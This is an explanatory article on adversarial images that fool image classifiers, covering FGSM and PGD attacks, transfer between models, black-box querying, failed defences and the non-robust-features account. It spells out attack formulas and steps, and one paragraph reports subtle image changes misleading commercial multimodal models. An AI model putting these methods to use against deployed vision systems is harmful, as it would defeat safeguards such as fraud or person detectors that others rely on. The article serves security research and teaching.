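# Adversarial and artistic images that fool image classifiers, and what they show about machine vision

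## How an image classifier works and what counts as fooling it

An image classifier is a computer model that takes an image and scores each label in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat", "school bus" or "iPod". The label with the highest score is its answer. People can make classifiers give wrong answers with changes to a photograph that are too faint to notice, or with a collage, a drawing, a printed shirt or a handwritten word. Security researchers make such images to find weaknesses, and vision scientists make them to learn which features of an image a model relies on. Artists have used them to expose the assumptions behind the labels and the training photographs. The practice is older than modern image models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to theoretical work in 1988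 and attacks on spam filters in 2004.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, holds 150,528 numbers. For each label, the simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant.

A toy example from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) uses an image with four pixel values (56, 231, 24 and 2) and three labels (cat, dog and ship). The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is about 61, so the classifier picks "dog", the label with the highest score.

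Modern image classifiers are neural networks made of many layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear rule, often replacing negative results with zero. The last layer produces one score per label. Training sets the weights, so nobody specifies by hand what the layers should respond to.

Scores can be any size, so a final step, the softmax function, turns them into shares that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". The powers are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which total 23.80, so the shares are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. "Cat" is the top label, and its share, 0.844, is the classifier's confidence.

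Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, not on how high they are. A photograph of a teapot might match the same three labels poorly, scoring −2, −5 and −6, and "cat" would still get a confidence of 0.94. High confidence means only that one label scored much higher than the others on the list, so the object it names may not be in the image.

### ImageNet and its thousand labels

The list comes from the training set, the labelled photographs from which the model learns. For most of the classifiers in this field, that is the subset of ImageNet described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing. Each image has one label. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a classifier trained on it must give one of the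 thousand names to any image it receives, even a page of text or television static.

The thousand names are an odd selection. In their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) count 118 dog breeds but only three categories of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The classifier will label a portrait of anybody else as something other than a person, perhaps a garment.

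To label the images, the organisers collected candidate pictures for each category from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five errors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found more problems in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. They estimate that 15 to 21% of the validation images show objects from several categories. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least eleven other categories, including a printer, a desk and an iPod. Some categories also overlap by definition. An Indian elephant, for example, is also a "tusker", which has its own label.

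The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the workers only had to confirm a proposed label, and nobody asked them whether another would fit as well or better. But some labels are simply wrong. Kisel and colleagues found many real tigers under "tiger cat", a label meant for striped domestic cats.

### Four kinds of model

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A CNN slides the same small filters across the whole image and combines their outputs layer by layer. A filter in the first layer covers only a few pixels, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only in later layers.

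*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer (ViT), which does not use this arrangement. It divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. An image 224 pixels square, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 pixels square. After training on very large image collections, ViT compared well with the best CNNs of the time.

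CLIP is a family of models that learn from captions instead of a list of categories. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, so that an image and its caption end up with similar numerical descriptions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a list of labels and CLIP returns the one whose description is closest to the image's. The user can easily change the list, but CLIP can still only choose a label that is on it, and the wording of the labels matters. Kisel and colleagues point out that ImageNet has two categories called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and the word alone does not distinguish them.

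A detector locates objects as well as labelling them, usually by drawing a box around each. Unlike a classifier, it can return nothing, so fooling a detector often means making it miss something, typically a person. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this tends to be harder than fooling a classifier because the manipulation has to work in many candidate boxes of different sizes.

### Keeping the weights and changing the pixels

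Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. For the cat above, with a confidence of 0.844, the loss is 0.17. If the scores changed to 2 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", with "ship" still at 0, the confidence in "cat" would fall to 0.36, the top label would become "dog" and the loss would rise to 1.02.

Calculus gives, for every weight in the network, the amount by which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The list of these amounts is the gradient. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over a great many images. An attacker can run the same calculation on the other input. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from MIT, set the two problems side by side, with θ for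 the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image:

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)
- attack: keep θ, and choose a small δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The gradient with respect to the image, or input gradient, shows which direction of change in each pixel value increases the classifier's error. In the four-pixel example, the weights show that lowering the first three pixels and raising the fourth brings the "cat" score closer to the "dog" score. Changing each pixel by one unit narrows the gap between the two scores by 1.3 + 1.8 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 7.1, which is far too little to close a gap of more than 500. But a real photograph has 150,528 values to adjust, and their small effects add up when every adjustment pushes the same way. Random noise rarely has this result because most of its effects cancel.

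The attacker also needs a limit on the change, since without one they could replace the whole picture. The usual limit is the perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single pixel value may change, as a fraction of 255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses ε = 16/255, so a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. Its attacks typically take ten steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeds the limit. Perturbations of this size are sometimes visible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most of the recent perturbations were large enough to see.

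An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, an untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the classifier gives any label except "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the chosen label, such as "dog". Targeted attacks take more work. Wang and colleagues allow them 300 steps, compared with ten for untargeted attacks.

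### Access to the model, and transfer

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute an input gradient. Researchers call having the weights white-box access, and it is normal for models that anyone can download. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers. Some services return a confidence for each label, which the attacker can use to estimate the gradient by trial and error. Others return only the top label, so the attacker has to search for where changes to the image change the label. Even so, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

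An attacker can also avoid queries by making the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then trying it on the target. Transfer is the tendency of such an image to fool a model that wasn't used to make it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the strict version of this attack, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the image.

How well this works varies enormously. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images from 1,000 photographs on one CNN, ResNet-50, and counted how often each of several other models then gave a wrong label. These are some of their results for untargeted attacks, in per cent:

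| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (CNN) | Inception-v3 (CNN) | ViT | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA, a later refinement | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Taking ten steps instead of one made the attack nearly perfect on ResNet-50 but less effective on the other models, presumably because the perturbation became more specific to ResNet-50. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, more than made up for that drop. Images made on a CNN fooled the transformers less often than they fooled the other CNNs, but GRA fooled the Swin transformer more often than any of the simpler methods fooled VGG-16. Saying that an image "transfers" is therefore not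 very informative without naming the method and both models.

### Kinds of manipulation, and who decides what is wrong

Small perturbations are one of several ways to fool an image classifier. They have had most of the attention and produced the field's best-known image, a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. Composites combine parts or properties of different pictures, such as a photograph of a cat with elephant skin. Added text puts a written word into the scene. Free drawing, by hand or by computer search, starts without a photograph. Physical objects such as spectacle frames, stickers or clothes must keep fooling the classifier as the distance, angle and light change, and the attacker doesn't control the camera.

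Gilmer and colleagues sort manipulations by what the attacker is free to do. At one extreme, a person comparing the altered image with the original must not be able to tell them apart. At the other, the attacker can submit anything. In intermediate cases, only the content has to survive. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can visibly crop or re-film it, because the audience doesn't mind, as long as copy-detection software fails to match it. They complained that much of the research on defences assumed invisible changes without naming an attacker who would need them.

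Some field evidence supports them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system for detecting fraudulent web pages. The system had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and the researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients.

An image fools a model only if the model's answer is wrong, so someone has to decide what the right answer is. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) treat this as a real difficulty in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. No objective test determines what a picture shows in the way that one determines whether a number is prime, least of all when the picture no longer records a physical scene. They adopt the common solution, which is to take the label people gave the unaltered photograph and assume that the label remains correct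 after a small perturbation.

For small perturbations, it is reasonable to assume that the altered image keeps the original's correct label, since anyone can still see a panda in the altered panda image. This assumption is less useful for other kinds of images. A cat with elephant skin has no single unaltered original, and calling "elephant" a mistake assumes that outline matters more than surface texture. For a drawing made from scratch, the experimenter can only ask people what they see. Some may see nothing, an answer that a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot give.

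## The panda labelled a gibbon, and perturbations too small to notice

Work on image classifiers long rested on an assumption that few people stated: if a model labels a photograph correctly, it will also label correctly any image that is almost identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this is false. For each image x they picked a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give it:

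- minimise the size of r
- subject to: the network labels x + r as l, and every pixel value stays within its valid range

For a neural network, the smallest change that produces the wrong label generally can't be found exactly, so the researchers used a standard optimisation routine to reduce both the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They adjusted the balance between the two until the label changed.

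The search succeeded for every image and network they tried. In their best-known examples, AlexNet, an early CNN trained on ImageNet, labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich". The alterations are so faint that the authors printed them at ten times their real strength.

Random noise is much less effective than these perturbations at fooling a classifier. The MNIST dataset contains images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misread every digit. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy was still 51%.

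Some perturbations made to fool one network also fooled another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. The smallest perturbations that fooled the first network on every test digit fooled the second on only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks had no training images in common, so the errors could not all come from the quirks of one training set.

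Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets" among the possible images. The pockets would be too improbable to appear in a test set, but almost every photograph would have one nearby, much as every real number has a rational number nearby. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers could enlarge a change in its input. The limits ran from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of nearly 800,000 for the whole network. A limit that high rules out very little, but it doesn't show that real changes grow that much.

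### The fast gradient sign method

A year later, two of the same researchers proposed a simpler explanation and a much faster attack. The panda comes from their paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, another CNN trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the attack had changed each pixel value by only about 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

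The method follows from the input gradient. Write L for the loss and g₁, g₂ and so on for its gradient with respect to each pixel value. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Each δ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, and each affects only its own term. To make the sum as large as possible, the attacker sets a δ to +ε where the gradient is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The size of the gradient at a pixel doesn't affect this choice, only its sign does. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

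x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the whole input gradient, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is 0). For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the method needs only one gradient calculation per image, which makes it practical for producing adversarial examples in bulk.

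Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several networks. One of them misclassified around 1% of ordinary MNIST digits. When they altered the digits with ε = 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits easy for people to read, that network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

### How tiny changes add up

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts with a simple classifier that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. For the same ε, the effect on the score therefore grows with n.

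Suppose an image has 150,528 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each value by 0.004, about one step of the 0–255 scale. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.00004 to the score, and together they add about 6. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of √n, here about 388, so the score typically shifts by 388 × 0.00004, or about 0.016.

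Suppose two labels start with equal scores, so each has a confidence of 50%. If the aligned changes raise one score by 6, the confidence in that label rises to 99.8%, while random changes of the same size raise the score by 0.016 and the confidence to 50.4%. To match the aligned changes, the random ones would have to be 388 times larger, which is more than the whole range from black to white. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixel values, so aligned changes to it are only 28 times as effective as random ones. This is probably one reason attacks on digits need larger changes than attacks on photographs.

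For a linear classifier, FGSM gives the worst possible perturbation of its size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are not linear, but researchers design them to behave almost linearly over much of their range because that makes them easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit step by step along the FGSM direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, since it means that almost any large enough step in roughly the right direction will fool the network.

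It would also explain transfer, if networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights and so share many bad directions. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a neural network and gave them to two other models. When both the neural network and a linear classifier were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, gave the same wrong label as the neural network in 54.3% of their shared errors. The RBF network misread 55.4% of adversarial digits made to fool it, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train.

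### Where the linear account falls short

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all of the errors, and later experiments show where that explanation fails. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, ten steps fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as one step did. If the loss had risen in a straight line all the way to ε, a single step would have been the strongest possible attack.

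In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that some adversarial perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and that the match with the gradient got worse as the perturbations grew. For small ε, the loss was often close enough to linear that one gradient step worked about as well as many. The linear account therefore describes the loss well only very close to the original photograph.

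If linearity were the whole problem, removing it should help. One proposed defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 and small changes in the value often make no difference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence to 1% at ε = 0.015, no better than an ordinary network. This is limited evidence against the linear account, because counting the ones in each row gives back roughly the original value, so the rest of the network can still behave almost linearly.

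The argument also does little to explain why training produces weights that line up with patterns people don't notice. Researchers later proposed explanations based on non-robust features and superposition.

### Projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes as the image changes, the attacker should keep recalculating it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, does this as follows:

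1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the trimming in step 4, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL))

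Suppose the limit ε is 8 and the step size α is 2, on the 0–255 scale. A pixel with an original value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 108, where the limit stops it. If changes to other pixels then reverse the gradient at this one, the next step lowers it to 106. FGSM cannot make this kind of correction because it takes only one step.

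The loss has many separate peaks, so an attack like this might get stuck on a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. They noted that isolated higher peaks could exist, but most later evidence has supported the conjecture.

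### Adversarial training and what it costs

The obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this using FGSM, giving equal weight to ordinary and altered digits. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped.

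FGSM turned out to be too weak a training partner when ε was large. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples learned to handle those particular examples and had no resistance to PGD. They proposed training against the strongest attack available and wrote the task as two nested problems:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within ε ]

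The inner problem is the attacker's task of finding the worst perturbation of an image for the current weights. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two, running PGD on each batch of images and then updating the weights on the results. The attack has to start again for each new batch because the weights have changed. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

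They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten categories such as airplanes and frogs. With ordinary training, their network labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly. With adversarial training at ε = 8/255, it labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain the need for larger networks by picturing a box around each training image that contains all its allowed perturbations. A robust classifier has to keep each whole box on the correct side of the boundary between labels, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points.

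The loss of about eight points on ordinary images has proved typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where a published figure existed for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images. The comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary models come from many different papers and training recipes. The gap has narrowed but not closed. Some researchers have argued from theory that it is unavoidable, while others think better training could remove it.

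### Why many early defences failed

Researchers proposed other defences that they said would avoid this drawback, or give more protection despite it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and whose creators claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, so attacks like PGD failed, but adversarial examples still existed and could be found in other ways. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

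Some defences put a step in front of the network that has no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression or thermometer encoding. To get round this, Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real defence but calculated the gradient as if a smooth approximation had taken its place. Compression, for example, returns nearly the same image it received, so they ignored it when calculating the gradient. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and their attack reduced it to 30%. That was lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone, probably because the combined defence had been trained against a weaker attack.

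Another defence resized each image at random and added a random border before classifying it, so that an attacker could not know which version the network would receive. The paper that proposed it reported 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack tested, and dismissed as computationally impossible a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random samples of those choices.

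Researchers had mostly tested these defences against existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about a defence can design a new attack against it. Athalye and colleagues therefore called for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They also listed symptoms of a misleading test, such as one-step attacks beating attacks with many steps, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, and attacks failing even with no limit on the perturbation.

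The remaining two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either. The accuracy claimed for one was already very low, while the other, the method of Mądry and colleagues, has held up since.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, made stronger tests routine. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes white-box and black-box methods. *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack was stronger than the original authors' tests for almost every defence. The late-2020 leaderboard includes three published defences with robust accuracy below 0.3% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a network with no defence. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported.

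### Robust accuracy in 2026

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.87% in that early version of the leaderboard and has since risen to 75.28%. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The table gives these results along with those for four ImageNet models that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) checked on a sample of 1,000 images. All accuracies are in per cent.

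| Test set | ε | Model | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.3 | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8 | 62.1 | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | Reznik and colleagues |
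| ImageNet | 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | Reznik and colleagues |

MeanSparse is a method for modifying a robust network after training. The two Swin-L results differ by 0.2 points, or two images in a sample of 1,000, which is too little to rank them. Results on the two test sets aren't directly comparable, because the ImageNet attacks are allowed to change each pixel value only half as much. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 91.0% of unaltered images right, about 12 points more than the most robust model.

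Perfect accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images may not be a sensible goal. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small experiment with the 2,629 test images that its best model got wrong under AutoAttack. The researchers showed the original and attacked versions to a few people and to GPT-4, and average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid as tests. In an image 32 pixels square, a perturbation of 8/255 can apparently change what the image shows, so the original label is no longer clearly right. They estimated a ceiling of about 90% from this experiment and the trend in larger models, and the best model is still about 15 points below that.

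A robust accuracy figure also covers only the kind of change the tester allowed. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against changes limited at each pixel gives only limited protection against attacks limited in another way, such as by the total change across the image. Reznik and colleagues used no such limits. They generated 1,008 new images on which two of the four robust models in the table disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices on the images made to target it about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. A model can therefore resist small perturbations and still categorize images very differently from people.

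Multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words, remain vulnerable too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that subtle changes to images misled current commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in most attempts.

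## The wrongly labelled training set that taught correct labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that trained networks respond to patterns people can't see because those patterns help them classify images correctly. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, including surface texture and patterns too faint for people to notice. On this account, an adversarial perturbation works by weakening the faint patterns of the correct category and adding those of another.

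For their main evidence, they trained a classifier on images that almost all had the wrong label. It then labelled many ordinary photographs correctly.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. To keep the definitions simple, they use only two labels, y = +1 (say, "cat") and y = −1 ("dog"), so the product y·f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct label. With E for the average over all labelled images:

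- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all allowed perturbations δ of each image.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose the shape of the ears gives an average y·f(x) of 0.9, and no allowed perturbation can lower this by more than 0.1. The worst-case average is 0.8, so the feature is robustly useful. A faint pattern in the fur might average 0.4, but if perturbations can lower that average by 1.0, the worst case is −0.6. The pattern therefore helps classify ordinary photographs but points to the wrong label under attack.

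Ilyas and colleagues also prove results for a simple case in which each category forms a bell-shaped cloud of data points. A version with just two independent measurements of an animal shows why accurate classifiers rely on brittle features. The first measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, and the most accurate classifier adds ten times the second to the first and answers "cat" if the total is positive.

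An average cat scores 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. If an attacker lowers the first measurement by 0.3, the score is 1.7 and the answer is still "cat". If the attacker lowers the second by 0.3, the score is 1 − 2 = −1 and the answer becomes "dog". A classifier that ignored the second measurement would resist this attack, but it would be right about 84% of the time instead of 92%. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy for the same reason. This loss isn't inevitable, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds a brittle one.

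### Training on the wrong labels

The experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels.
2. Take a training image and choose a target label for it.
3. Use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the target label.
4. Put the perturbed image into a new training set, with the target as its label.
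5. Do this for every training image, then train a new classifier from scratch on the new set.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel value. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could be at most 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2 steps per value on the 0–255 scale. A perturbed deer still looks like a deer, so a person would consider the label "dog" a mistake.

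They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, an image's visible content has almost no connection with its new label. With fixed targets, images in each category always get the label of the next category on the list, so every deer is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "frog". The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a classifier that learned this rule would get ordinary photographs wrong.

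They also ran the experiment on nine broad groups of ImageNet categories, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary test images. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the ImageNet groups.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets as labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
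| Perturbed images, fixed targets as labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The result for fixed targets is more surprising. In the new classifier's training set, every visible dog was labelled "frog", and the only images labelled "dog" showed deer, with perturbations that had made the first classifier label them "dog". Yet on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the new classifier gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, only 16.2% of the time. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the target category. If they had only exploited quirks in the first classifier's weights, they would have had no connection with real dogs, and the new classifier should have labelled dogs "frog".

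With random targets, a perturbation towards "dog" may make the visible features very slightly more dog-like. Because those features started out unrelated to the new labels, even this slight link could teach the classifier something. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this effect accounts for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. With fixed targets, the effect can't explain the accuracy, because the visible features are then strongly associated with the wrong label.

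A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to make the perturbations, with fixed targets, the new classifier gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. It had learned to recognise the visible objects under the wrong names. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones.

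### Removing the brittle features

If non-robust features make classifiers vulnerable, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make such a "robustified" training set using an adversarially trained classifier. For each training image, they recorded the numbers in the layer just before the classifier's output scores. They then took another image, chosen at random, and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same numbers. They gave the resulting image the first image's label. The features that the robust classifier used should then match the label, while anything left over from the starting image should be unrelated to the label.

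As a check, they made another set in the same way with an ordinary classifier. Those images mostly still looked like the random starting images. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. Attack size is measured by the total change to an image.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
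| Ordinary, on images made with an ordinary classifier | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

The robustified images alone made a large difference, since the training method stayed the same. But the resulting classifier was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later tests found a larger gap. Crawford and colleagues measured 42.2% accuracy for their version under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where their adversarially trained classifier kept 61.6%. They found that most of the successful attacks at 8/255 exploited non-robust features, so the robustified images must still have contained some. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training data affect vulnerability, but it doesn't show what would happen if every non-robust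 feature were removed.

### Why attacks transfer, and what the authors did not claim

Non-robust features could also explain transfer. If a faint pattern really occurs in photographs of dogs, separately trained networks are likely to learn it, and a perturbation that adds the pattern will mislead all of them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the wrongly labelled images with fixed targets. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made on the original ResNet-50. The explanation predicts this link, though five kinds of network are a small sample.

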